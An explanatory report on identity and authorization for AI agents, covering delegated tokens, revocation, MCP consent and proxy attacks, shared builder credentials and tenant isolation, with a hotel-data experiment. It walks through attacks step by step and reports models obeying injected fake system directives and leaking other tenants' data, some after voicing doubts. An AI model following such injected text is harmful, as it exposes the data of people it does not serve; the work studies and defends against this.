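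The paper's own broker is about 160 lines of Python between the agents and their tools. The first token is based on the user's sign-in. Whenever an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new short-lived token with further restrictions and binds it to the receiving agent, so that no other agent can use it or pass it on. At every tool call, the broker checks the token's signature, holder, restrictions and revocation status without consulting a model. It also adds the delegation chain to a log designed to reveal tampering.

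The broker blocked the attacks in all four scenarios and 11 direct attacks on its design. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Across 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held the broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

The 200,000 failed forgeries are weak evidence, since a random string almost never matches a sound cryptographic signature. They mainly rule out gross programming errors. The 11 direct attacks are more informative because they included removing restrictions and delegating a token the attacker did not hold, but Dantuluri and Sundi devised both the attacks and the defence. The comparison of 1.5 with 8,100 depends on the simulation, because 8,100 is the total number of actions they put into the synthetic environment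 and 1.5 is the average number they delegated. Doubling the number of actions in the environment would have doubled the ratio without improving the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and emphasise instead that the sub-agent's reach does not grow with the environment.

It is reasonable to test what a hijacked agent can do by replacing the model with a script, because a script can attempt the most harmful actions. But it can't show whether a real agent could finish its work with so few permissions. The simulation also supplied each task with the correct list of actions, whereas Ana's software would have to derive that list from a sentence. Kasselman and colleagues leave this translation, which may be the hardest part, out of their framework. If the list is too short, the agent fails, and users will press for broader permissions.

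VotalAI benefits from the finding that frameworks lack these protections because it sells LLM Shield, a product it says follows the same principles. The measurements do not apply to LLM Shield, which uses different mechanisms from the tested broker, and VotalAI has not released the broker for others to test. The findings about the frameworks are easier to trust because outsiders can inspect the same public code, and an independent audit from June 2026 reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. The ratings for MCP are less reliable because one of the paper's tables lists partial support for revocation and another lists none.

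### Misuse within the delegated scope

Attenuation can't stop the misuse of rights that a task needs. In the calculation above, the invoice agent keeps the rights to read North's ledger and to email North's customers. Suppose a customer's reply contains a hidden line that makes the agent send that customer a list of what the other customers owe. Both rights are in E1, so the ledger service and the mail service will each accept the agent's call. The delegated token will correctly name Ana and the agent, even though Ana didn't want the list sent.

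Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks the confused deputy, which they define as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A broker that checks only authorization cannot detect such a use, so their result must come from a test in which the attacker wanted something outside the delegated task. Their security goal, that a hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated authority, is more modest and more defensible.

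More specific permissions reduce the problem. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several programs inside one service. Each token applies to a single transaction and its details, such as the amount of a payment, so a thief can't use it for a larger one. It protects against a hijacked agent only if trusted software set the amount before the model read any hostile text. Tobin South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, which would limit the size of a mass mailing but still allow the first wrong email. Per-call authorization would have to stop that email by comparing its recipient and contents with Ana's request.

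### Proving which program is calling

An actor token is only useful if another program cannot obtain one in the agent's name. A workload identity lets a running program, called a workload, prove which program it is without a permanent password. In SPIFFE, a widely used system for this, a provisioning service collects information about the program and the platform it runs on, checks this information against local policy, and issues a short-lived credential with a cryptographic key, which it renews automatically.

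Kasselman and colleagues would give every agent exactly one such identifier and keep all credentials away from the language model, because an attacker could manipulate the model into revealing them. They reject static API keys, the long-lived secret strings that many services still accept, because a key doesn't prove who is using it and is hard to replace regularly.

A workload identity shows which program is calling, but the program still passes the same checks after someone has hijacked its model. SPIFFE also depends on control over the machines involved. North can use it to verify an agent on its own servers, but Tobin South points out that it does not naturally extend to agents that another organisation runs.

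Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST warns that agents' keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token bound to its holder also requires proof that the caller has a particular private key, so someone who finds only the token in a log cannot use it. In mutual TLS, the agent gives this proof when it opens the encrypted connection, and in DPoP, a newer method, it signs a proof for each request. In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Binding does not protect against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent uses its own token and key.

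### Revoking a chain of tokens

Suppose North's IT department revokes Ana's access at 9:05, while the ledger sub-agent is working for her. The sub-agent's token may keep working, because an exchange under RFC 8693 creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. The standard leaves it to each implementation whether to pass on a revocation. The delay hardly matters if the sub-agent's token lasts one minute, but with a token that lasts an hour, the sub-agent may be able to read North's ledger until after ten.

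Short credential lifetimes are thus the simplest protection. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes agents that present a signed statement of identity to obtain an access token. After the platform stops signing these statements, access can continue for the remaining life of the last statement plus the life of a token obtained with it. Carleton's sample statement lasts five minutes, so if the access token lasts ten, the agent may keep its access for up to fifteen minutes.

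Faster revocation requires services to communicate with each other. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a sign-in service notify others that it has ended a session or disabled an account, and Kasselman and colleagues would require recipients to stop using the affected tokens and any stored access decisions. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can cancel a token and every token derived from it because all tool calls go through the broker, but no agent can work while the broker is down. When agents narrow tokens offline, there may be no central record of the derived tokens. Tobin South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved.

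Revoking an agent's tokens also leaves its account in place, often with permissions in several other services. When North retires an agent for good, it needs to delete the agent's identity and every permission attached to it, as it would for an employee who leaves. Companies use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts across services. SCIM could do this for agents too, and Tobin South describes experimental work to add support for them.

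### Agents that run without a user

Ana might schedule the reminders for six every Monday morning, when she is asleep and her sign-in has expired. For such cases, RFC 8693 allows the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent can use to obtain new access tokens. The agent still acts for Ana, and "sub" still names her. The authorization server should check her current rights at each run, not the rights she had when she created the schedule. If she has since moved to a job without access to customer debts, U has shrunk and the reminders should stop.

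Alternatively, the agent can act on its own behalf with its own rights, so that "sub" names the agent. This fits a nightly backup, which is the firm's work rather than Ana's. Listing her as the requester of every backup because she once pressed a button would be misleading. North still needs to know who is responsible for the agent, a person often called its sponsor.

Long tasks may also need an approval partway through. An authorization server can send a request to Ana's phone through the CIBA protocol, and the agent can do other work while it waits. Kasselman and colleagues concede that CIBA was not designed for questions that arise mid-task. They also propose that any confirmation given in the agent's own window should count only after the authorization server turns it into a grant. NIST adds that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading them.

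Carleton explains why many agents with no user share one credential. Employees create agents for a channel or project but usually lack the authority to issue credentials for the services those agents need. An administrator therefore sets up one credential for all of them, and the service can no longer distinguish one agent's actions from another's. In Carleton's design, the administrator approves the agent platform once, and the platform signs a statement identifying each agent by a permanent identifier that it never reuses. The platform must also use a separate issuer for each customer, so a ledger service could distinguish North's agents from South's by which issuer signed the statement, without relying on a label inside it. The draft is exploratory, and many sections are still placeholders. Carleton works at Anthropic but says the draft does not represent the company's position.

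When Ana leaves North, the effect depends on whose authority the agent uses. An agent that acts for her loses access once IT disables her account, so customers stop receiving reminders, and nobody may notice for weeks. An agent with its own rights is more dangerous because it keeps running with nobody responsible for it. North's directory should therefore link each agent to a sponsor and alert someone when that sponsor leaves. A successor can then accept the agent, review its permissions and reapprove its schedule. If the agent acts for a person, North must calculate its access from the successor's rights instead of Ana's, even if some tasks stop working.

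Carleton notes that when an agent is retired, an authorization server currently receives no signal that the agent's identifier is permanently out of use, and that the agent's documents need a new owner.

### Standards and products in late 2026

The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), published alongside Tobin South's paper in October 2025, reported that existing standards could secure simple agents within one organisation, but not agents that delegate repeatedly or work across organisations. Over the following year, engineers proposed many ways to fill this gap. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards such as RFC 8693.

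The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further than most. An IETF working group on workload identity adopted it, and by September 2026 the group's own draft had replaced it. Adoption means the group will work on the text, not that it has agreed on a standard. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) and *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) also combine existing mechanisms rather than introducing new ones. Dantuluri and Sundi complained that no standard profile issued tokens that were narrower at each hop, bound to the receiving agent and short-lived. In the same month, Kumar (2026) submitted a draft that combines token exchange for attenuated delegation with holder-bound tokens. The components therefore exist, but products from different vendors still lack a common way to assemble them.

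NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and a collection of resources on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI. The centre is still collecting comments and has not decided whether to build a demonstration.

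Tobin South lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta among new services that give agents their own identities and let administrators find, approve and audit them much like employees. The same paper warns that these services work together only to a limited extent. A company that uses Entra for its staff may find it convenient to register its agents there too, but registration alone does not make an outside ledger service check both names in a token.

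Older services may not support delegated tokens. A ledger service that reads only the "sub" claim will treat the sub-agent's token as Ana's own and log only her. If the ledger accepts only an API key, a gateway can check the delegated token and then call the ledger with the key. Only the gateway's log will then name Ana and the agent, and anyone who obtains the key can bypass both the check and that log.

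## Consent and credentials that several users share

Ana normally has to consent before an outside service lets the invoice agent use her account. The service stores her consent so that she doesn't have to give it every time. A confused-deputy failure occurs when software applies the stored consent to a program Ana did not approve, or uses her credential for a colleague's request.

### How consent becomes a token

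Suppose North keeps its contracts with an outside file service, where the invoice agent looks up payment terms for Ana. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification sets out the OAuth steps. The agent's MCP client finds out which authorization server issues tokens for the service. It then generates a random secret and opens Ana's browser at that server. The request contains the client's ID, the permissions it wants, a hash of the secret, and a redirect URI, the address the browser should return to.

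Ana signs in, and a consent page shows her which client program is requesting which permissions. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser to the redirect URI with an authorization code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and presents the secret it created for this request to prove that it made the request. This check, known as PKCE, prevents someone who has stolen only the code from exchanging it for a token.

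The authorization server also records Ana's grant of these permissions to this client. It may set a cookie in her browser so that the consent page doesn't appear when the same client asks again. But the server identifies a client only by its ID, so if several programs share one ID, Ana's approval of one covers them all.

### The MCP proxy failure

The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes how an attacker can exploit a client ID shared through a proxy, which is an MCP server that connects many MCP clients to another company's service. The proxy uses the same client ID at that service for every MCP client. Each MCP client also has its own ID at the proxy. It can obtain this ID through dynamic client registration, in which it registers itself by sending details such as its redirect URI, and nobody has to review them.

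If Ana has connected the invoice agent to the file service through such a proxy, the attack works as follows:

1. When Ana approved the connection, the file service's authorization server set a cookie recording her consent to the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, with a redirect URI on the attacker's own server.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
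4. Ana clicks it, and the proxy forwards her browser to the file service's authorization server under the proxy's usual ID.
5. That server finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy issues an authorization code for the new client, and Ana's browser delivers it to the attacker's server.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token at the proxy and can now use the file service as Ana.

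PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the request and so has the secret. The file service applied its own rule correctly, since Ana had consented to the proxy. The proxy is the confused deputy because it used her consent for a client she had never heard of.

The attack is possible only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the other company's authorization server.
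- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically, each with its own ID.
- The other company's server sets a consent cookie after the first authorization.
- The proxy does not ask for consent to each MCP client before forwarding the user.

The last condition is the easiest for the proxy's operator to remove, because the cookie belongs to another company and the proxy may need a fixed ID if that company's server does not support dynamic registration. With per-client consent, the proxy keeps a list of the client IDs each user has approved and checks it before forwarding the browser in step 4. The attacker's client is not on Ana's list, so the proxy shows her a consent page with the client's name, the permissions and the redirect URI. The attacker can name the client "Invoice Agent" but can't hide the unfamiliar redirect URI, though Ana could still approve the client without reading the page.

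The proxy must also wait for Ana to approve the client on the consent page before it stores a random value in a cookie and forwards her browser. When the browser returns, the proxy accepts it only if the value it brings back matches the one in the cookie. If the proxy sets the cookie before she approves, an attacker can craft a request that skips the page. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists consent page bypass among nine types of flaw in remote MCP servers, so an auditor should confirm that the page exists and test whether it can be bypassed.

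### Token audience and passthrough

For each request, the invoice agent should present one token to the proxy, and the proxy should present a different one to the file service. Some servers instead forward the token they received, a practice called token passthrough, which MCP forbids.

The risk arises when a server ignores a token's audience, the service for which the authorization server issued it. Suppose Ana has also connected the agent to a currency converter, and the converter and the ledger's tool server trust the same authorization server. The converter receives one of Ana's tokens with every call. If the tool server checks only the token's signature, expiry time and user, the converter's operator can present the token to it and read North's ledger. These checks pass because the token is genuine and Ana may read the ledger, but she never allowed the converter to read it.

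Forwarding a token also makes the logs misleading. If the tool server passes the agent's token to the ledger service, the ledger service may log the agent as its caller, even though the tool server made the call. If the tool server can't read a token issued for another service, its own log can't distinguish one client from another. Each service may also rely on the other to validate the token. A thief with a stolen token could then use the tool server as a relay, and neither log would identify the thief's program.

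The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a server to reject any token not issued for it. To call another service, the server must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. It might obtain this token through token exchange.

For the audience check to work, the authorization server needs the address of the service where the client will use the token. RFC 8707, the standard for "resource indicators", has the client send this web address in a "resource" parameter, both when it requests authorization and when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server can then restrict the token to that address.

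RFC 8707 binds a token to a service, but not to a tenant, a conversation or a particular action. If North and South use the ledger at the same address, their tokens have the same audience. Separate addresses for the two firms would make their tokens distinguishable by the audience check, and MCP advises clients to give the most specific address they can.

Clients must send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it. Such a server may issue a token with no usable audience, which a compliant tool server has to refuse. The operator then needs a different authorization server or another way to verify the token's intended recipient. Switching off the check would get the agent running again, but it would also let the currency converter access the ledger again.

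### What changed in July 2026

OAuth developed around services that many clients use. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that in MCP, one client talks to many servers, each of which may have a different authorization server, so the client can confuse the authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, the attacker runs one of them and gets the client to attribute an honest server's response to the attacker's server. The client then sends the honest server's authorization code to the attacker.

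The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 requires clients to check who issued an authorization response. The client records the expected issuer before opening the browser. If the response contains an "iss" parameter, which names the actual issuer, the client must compare the two before sending the authorization code anywhere. The revision only recommends that authorization servers include "iss". If a server neither includes it nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject responses that omit it.

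The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, though it remains available for older authorization servers. Its replacement, the Client ID Metadata Document, uses a web address as the client's ID. The developer publishes the program's name and permitted redirect URIs at that address. An attacker can copy the name "Invoice Agent" but can't publish a document at the real developer's address.

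This protection is weaker for programs on a user's own computer, whose redirect URIs point back to that computer. Another program there could present the same client ID and receive the code. The proxy attack may also still work after the change. MCP requires a proxy to obtain consent for each "dynamically registered client", but an attacker could instead publish a metadata document with a redirect URI on a hostile server. A proxy that accepts such documents therefore also needs to obtain consent for each client.

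In a third change, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* rules require a client to store the credentials it receives at registration under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and never to use them with another server. If a service switches to a new authorization server, the client has to register again.

Companies can also approve access centrally instead of asking each employee for consent. The Model Context Protocol supports this through an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which its maintainers declared stable in June 2026. In its sign-in service, North's IT department would choose which MCP servers each group of employees may use. When Ana signs in, the client receives a signed statement about her and exchanges it for an access token at each server's authorization server. She sees no consent pages and can't connect a personal account by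 mistake. Okta was the first sign-in service to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, and Asana, Atlassian and Figma were among the first to support it on their servers.

This seems right for a ledger, since the data belongs to North, not Ana. But Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* notes that the extension determines only whether a user may access a given server. Whether Ana may write off a particular debt there is a separate decision.

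Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the revision's authorization changes clarify which parties trust each other and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. The changes make it harder to confuse two servers or two clients, but they don't distinguish between two people using the same client. If the backend sends Carla's request with Ana's token, the issuer, client and audience are all correct, and the ledger logs Ana. The changes also don't record which firm Ben is working for today. Authorization remains optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the protocol without identifying anyone.

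### Looking up the right token

An agent that serves many people has to store many tokens, and the backend must find the right one for each call. The key used to store and look up each token needs at least five parts: tenant, user, client, issuer and resource. MCP's rule about issuers covers only the issuer part.

Suppose the ledger's provider runs one authorization server, "books-auth", for both firms. Ben is working on North's accounts, so the backend looks up this key:

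```
(North, Ben, invoice-agent, books-auth, ledger)
```

The store also contains five newer tokens, each of which differs from this one in a single field. If the programmer leaves that field out of the key, the two tokens have the same key and the newer one overwrites the older. The lookup then returns the wrong token:

| Field left out | Token returned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Ben's token for South's books | South's figures end up in North's accounts |
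| User | Ana's token for North's books | Ben acts with Ana's rights, and the ledger logs Ana |
| Client | Ben's token for a year-end agent | The invoice agent can post entries, which Ben allowed only the year-end agent to do |
| Issuer | Ben's token from a new authorization server that the provider is testing | The ledger should refuse the token |
| Resource | Ben's token for the provider's payment service | The ledger should refuse the token, but has now received it |

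The first three mistakes are the hardest to notice because the ledger accepts the token and the agent returns a plausible answer. Leaving the issuer or resource out of the key usually causes an error that a developer will probably see, but it can still leak credentials. If the ledger and the payment service belonged to different companies, the ledger's operator would now hold a token for Ben's payments. Without the issuer, the backend might also send a refresh token to the wrong authorization server, whose operator could try to use it at the right one.

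The backend has to take the user and tenant from the verified session, not from the model. If no token matches all five fields, the backend should ask the user to connect the account. Falling back to a token that matches only four would bring back the failures in the table.

### Agents that use their builder's credentials

In some products, the lookup returns the same person's token whoever is asking. Microsoft Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without programming and share them with colleagues. The builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can use their own account to connect a tool to the agent. If Ana built an agent this way and shared it with everyone at North, a trainee could ask it to write off a debt. The ledger would check Ana's rights, allow the write-off and log it under her name.

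Microsoft (2026) lists this arrangement among ten common agent misconfigurations it has observed, but gives no figures for how common it is. In its example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to a company database and decides that an internal agent needs no sign-in. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten risks in that one agent. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of a bot that answers questions about Jira, a program for tracking work, for everyone in a Slack workspace. If the bot uses its maker's account, guest contractors can read project data that their own accounts can't access. Both examples are hypothetical, but they follow directly from how the product works and need no prompt injection.

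Sources disagree about whose credentials tools use by default. Microsoft says that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that makers receive a warning if they change this. But it also says in the same post that makers often use their own credentials because "it is the default setting of certain tools". BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio often preselects the maker's credentials, and its researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart calls them the default in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*. BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileged access, but Microsoft's post partly supports its finding. The default probably varies by tool, so an administrator should check each connection.

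Administrators can now forbid maker credentials. This control was due for general release on 25 August 2026, switched off by default, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio. Microsoft warns that turning it on immediately affects every existing agent in the chosen environment. Users must then sign in to each connected service, and the agent can do only what their own accounts permit. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working because nobody is there to sign in. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes a more selective control, planned for September, that would let makers build with their own credentials but block them from sharing the result.

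ChatGPT's workspace agents offer a similar choice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes "end-user accounts", where each person signs in, and "agent-owned accounts", where everyone uses one connection. An agent in Slack must use shared connections because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. OpenAI advises builders to connect a service account with only the access the agent needs, and warns that colleagues may otherwise act through the builder's personal account.

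A new agent can also gain access through a user's existing connections without new consent. The Decoder reports a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which one click on a manipulated ChatGPT link built and published an agent that used the victim's connections. No consent page appeared, because the victim had already approved those connections for other purposes. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after its disclosure, according to SecurityWeek. As in the proxy attack, the stored consent applied equally to a program the user had chosen and one an attacker had added.

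### When people may share a credential

A shared credential is legitimate if it gives nobody more than they may have. Let C be everything the credential permits, and let U₁ to Uₙ be what each of the n people who can use the agent may do or cause through it. Sharing is safe if

C ⊆ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ,

that is, if every one of them is entitled to everything in C. A connection that can only read North's published price list meets this condition for all its staff. So does a read-only connection to North's ledger in a channel that only its finance team can use. The nightly backup's service account meets it too, provided that only authorized staff can start the backup or see its results.

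The condition includes what people are allowed to have the agent do, so North can choose to let warehouse staff ask whether a customer has paid without letting them open the ledger. The shared credential should then belong to a tool that returns only "paid" or "unpaid", because instructions to the model would not be enough. OpenAI's "action constraints" can limit the requests an agent sends to an app, but they don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, an agent that may not search email for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing that word through another permitted search.

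Replacing Ana's account with a service account does not by itself satisfy the condition, because if the service account can write off debts, the trainee can still do so through the agent. The change does keep Ana's name off other people's actions, but the agent's software still has to record who made each request.

The condition can also stop holding when nothing about the agent has changed. OpenAI lets owners share an agent with a group, and new members get access automatically. If a contractor joins North's finance group, the intersection shrinks, but the agent's credential stays the same. Tobin South describes a related problem in a chat channel, where an agent acting for a chief financial officer may reveal salaries to everyone present. According to the paper, agents have no standard way to work out which permissions all members of a channel share. Until they do, North has to either review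 the shared credential whenever the group's membership changes or limit the group to people who have the same access to the ledger.

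## Fixing the tenant outside the model

Separate tokens for Ana, Ben and Carla don't determine which firm's books a query reads, because Ben holds valid tokens for both ledgers and many agents reach their database through one service account that can read everything. Software therefore has to fix the tenant for each request. Cloud providers faced this problem before language models could call tools, and most of their solution applies to agents.

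### One vendor with access to many accounts

*The confused deputy problem*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, describes a fictional vendor, Example Corp, that monitors its customers' cloud spending. Each customer uses its own AWS account to create a role, a set of permissions that an outside party can take on temporarily. The role's trust policy allows Example Corp to take on the role. The customer then gives Example Corp the role's full name.

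Role names aren't secret. Suppose North and South are both customers of Example Corp, and South enters the name of North's role as its own. Example Corp asks AWS for access to that role, and AWS grants it because North trusts Example Corp. South can then see North's account through Example Corp's service. As with Hardy's compiler, the name and the permission came from different parties.

The remedy is a second value called the external ID. Example Corp assigns a unique ID to each customer, say 12345 to North and 67890 to South, and North adds a condition to its trust policy that admits only requests carrying 12345. Whenever Example Corp takes on a role, its software attaches the ID of the customer it is working for. If South enters North's role name again, AWS refuses the request because it carries 67890, which South cannot change.

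That only works if the vendor generates the ID. AWS also tells vendors to try each new role without the ID, and not to store the role if the attempt succeeds, because success means the customer left out the condition. AWS doesn't treat the ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can read it. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, an older survey by a security company, recommends guarding it like a private key. Of the 90 vendors in the survey, 37 percent had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15 percent locked the field on their web page, but their servers accepted a changed value. If a vendor accepts a changed ID, secrecy is about the only protection left. If the vendor's software picks the ID, an attacker gains nothing by knowing another customer's ID, so AWS's position seems sound.

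AWS's own services can be confused deputies as well. CloudTrail, which records activity in an AWS account, can write its logs to a storage bucket in a different account if the bucket's policy trusts CloudTrail. If the policy identifies only CloudTrail and not the customer using it, any AWS customer who knows the bucket's name could direct logs into it. AWS therefore includes in these requests the account and resource the service is acting for. The bucket's owner can use the aws:SourceAccount condition to accept only requests made for one account, or aws:SourceArn to accept only those made for one resource, such as a single CloudTrail configuration.

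On 7 February 2024, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson of the training institute SANS reported a cross-cloud confused deputy flaw in Microsoft's Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' accounts, including those at AWS, for security weaknesses. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The cause was a faulty configuration template in Microsoft's public code repository, according to *Unauthorized Access to AWS Account Findings in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (BrandonE, 2024). Outsiders could see Defender's findings about a customer's AWS accounts if the customer had used the template, which was rare, and only under limited circumstances. The flaw was exploitable until 7 March 2024. Microsoft's *Authentication architecture for AWS connectors* now describes several checks that AWS makes before it lets Defender in, including conditions on each role that keep other Microsoft identities from using it.

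Evans cautions that a customer-specific value does not help if an attacker takes over the customer's account at the vendor, or the vendor itself. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, applies the precedent to AI agents and argues that an agent becomes a confused deputy because of how it operates, not because of a configuration error. The AWS case suggests that configuration still matters a good deal. If Example Corp replaced its monitoring program with an agent, the external ID would still protect North, but only if ordinary code, rather than the model, attached it.

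### The stochastic deputy

Many agent tools let the model choose the tenant. In a tool such as `list_invoices(firm, status)`, the model fills in the firm, and the server checks that the requester is entitled to it. Baig and colleagues consider this safe for ordinary programs, because an attacker who wants a different tenant must first change the program or steal its credential. When a model fills in the firm, prompt injection may be enough to change the tenant.

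By their definition, a deputy is stochastic if it meets three conditions:

1. It holds authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
2. Nothing guarantees that its selection is correct, and the same input may lead to different selections.
3. Instructions and data reach it through one channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the requester.

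A shared channel undermines the usual fix for confused-deputy access, which is to make the deputy check whose authority it is using. Baig and colleagues conclude that no security argument should depend on the deputy choosing correctly.

They also calculate what an attacker gains. Let Ent(p) be the set of tenants to which requester p is entitled, and Rows(t) the data of tenant t. The server accepts any tenant in Ent(p), so one successful injection can reach

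Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t in Ent(p),

which is everything belonging to every tenant in the entitlement. For Ana, that is North's data and nothing else. A validated parameter would have been enough to keep South's customers out of her list of overdue invoices. The formula matters for people like Ben, whose entitlement covers two ledgers while his work today concerns one. An accountant with forty clients would expose forty ledgers to a single poisoned invoice.

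Baig and colleagues studied hotels instead of ledgers. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, a Saudi company that runs a property-management system for many hotels on one shared database. Most users can access only a few hotels, but a hijacked agent working for the operator of a large portfolio could read the data of every hotel in it.

### Five invariants

The design tries to make the wrong request impossible to express, even if the model has been misled into attempting it. It relies on five properties, which the paper calls invariants.

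Interface invariance means no tool has an argument that selects a tenant. The invoice agent would get `list_invoices(status, limit)`, which has no field where it could write "South". This is the easiest of the five to build and the one the others depend on most.

Under context binding, the server takes the requester's entitlement only from a token signed by the sign-in service, never from a header or any other part of the request. The first version of the token parser accepted digits in any script, so a group name written with Arabic-Indic digits gave access to the same hotel as the name written with ordinary digits, although an administrator would have taken them for two different groups. The parser now accepts only 0 to 9. It also refuses a malformed grant outright, because if it skipped the bad entry, the user would lose some access without explanation and staff would look for an ordinary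 bug.

Enforcing the tenant filter below the tools prevents any tool from sending a query without it. If each tool has to add the filter itself, forty tools that each query thirty tables give programmers up to 1,200 opportunities to forget it. A query without the filter still runs without an error, but it also returns other tenants' rows.

Transitive scope closure extends the filter to every tenant-owned table that a query uses. Many queries combine several tables, and a filter on one does not restrict the others.

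Egress minimization removes personal data from results in the one function that all tool output passes through. Fandaqah's system masks contact details and dates of birth but leaves guests' names, because a front-desk manager who asks about today's arrivals needs them. The function selects data to mask by column name, so it also masks a hotel switchboard's number if the column is called "phone". No setting turns it off. In a random sample of 500 production records, it masked every phone number and let no email address through.

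Together, these properties are meant to ensure that an agent under an attacker's complete control still cannot read outside the requester's entitlement. Baig and colleagues argue for this but do not give a machine-checked proof. They assume that all data leaves through the guarded path and that the entitlements in the sign-in service are right. If an administrator puts Carla in North's group by mistake, every check will let her read North's ledger. They also assume that a database connection never passes from one person to another while it still carries the first person's scope.

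### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues measured the effect of the tenant parameter by giving agents hotel tasks and varying only the tools and instructions. Like Ben, the test user was entitled to access three hotels and was working in one. In the first arm, the tool had a hotel parameter, which the server checked against the user's entitlements. In the second, the tool had no hotel parameter, and the session determined the hotel. The third kept the parameter and added a standing instruction never to retrieve data from another hotel.

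The agents received four kinds of request. One was a harmless control. One was a plausible business request, in which the user claimed to be preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures from another hotel. The other two were injections, one posing as a system directive and one hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, four OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 mini and the Sol, Terra and Luna tiers of GPT-5.6) and two small open-weight models. There were 373 trials in all, with these results for the plausible request:

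| Tool | Trials | Trials in which the tool returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel parameter, validated | 41 | 26 |
| No hotel parameter | 56 | 0 |
| Hotel parameter with a prompt rule | 33 | 0 |

With the validated parameter, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials. The server allowed all 26 attempts, as expected, because it was built to serve any hotel in the entitlement, so the attempt rate is more informative. The three GPT-5.6 tiers declined in all 15 of their trials, while every other model tried every time, including Claude in all 18 of its trials. Some agents said that the request might not be authorized and then returned the data anyway.

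Without the parameter, the server accepted no call that named another hotel. The agent still obtained another hotel's data in 12 of the 56 runs, because the test harness had left the record of the session's scope unprotected. The scope therefore also has to be stored in a signed token that the agent cannot alter. The deployed system uses such tokens and refused every request that Baig and colleagues sent with a missing, expired or altered one, but they did not test whether it accepts a valid one.

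There were also no leaks with the prompt rule, but 15 of its 33 trials used the GPT-5.6 tiers, which had declined the same request without any rule. The evidence for the rule therefore comes only from Claude, which complied with the request in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of the 18 with it. That is a large effect, but 0 in 18 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18 percent. Nobody tested the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the models that most needed it.

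With the validated parameter, injections caused Gemini to leak in 27 of 36 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 18 of 36, while Claude leaked in none of 26 and the GPT-5.6 tiers in none of 30. GPT-5.4 mini followed every fake system directive but ignored every hidden guest note, so resistance to one kind of injection is weak evidence of resistance to the other. A company that switches models may therefore change its exposure without changing its own code.

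Baig and colleagues also report that the injections caused no leaks in the 108 trials in the other two arms, and take this as a sign that the interface prevents leaks. But all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same injections when the parameter was present. The case for removing the parameter doesn't depend on this result, because no model can fill in a field that doesn't exist.

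### Who selects the working tenant

Whether the 26 disclosures were failures is debatable. The user who made the request was entitled to all three hotels, and some managers do compare hotels. Baig and colleagues reply that telling a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one is a question of authority, which neither the model nor an injection detector can answer. That seems right, but their own design doesn't answer that question either.

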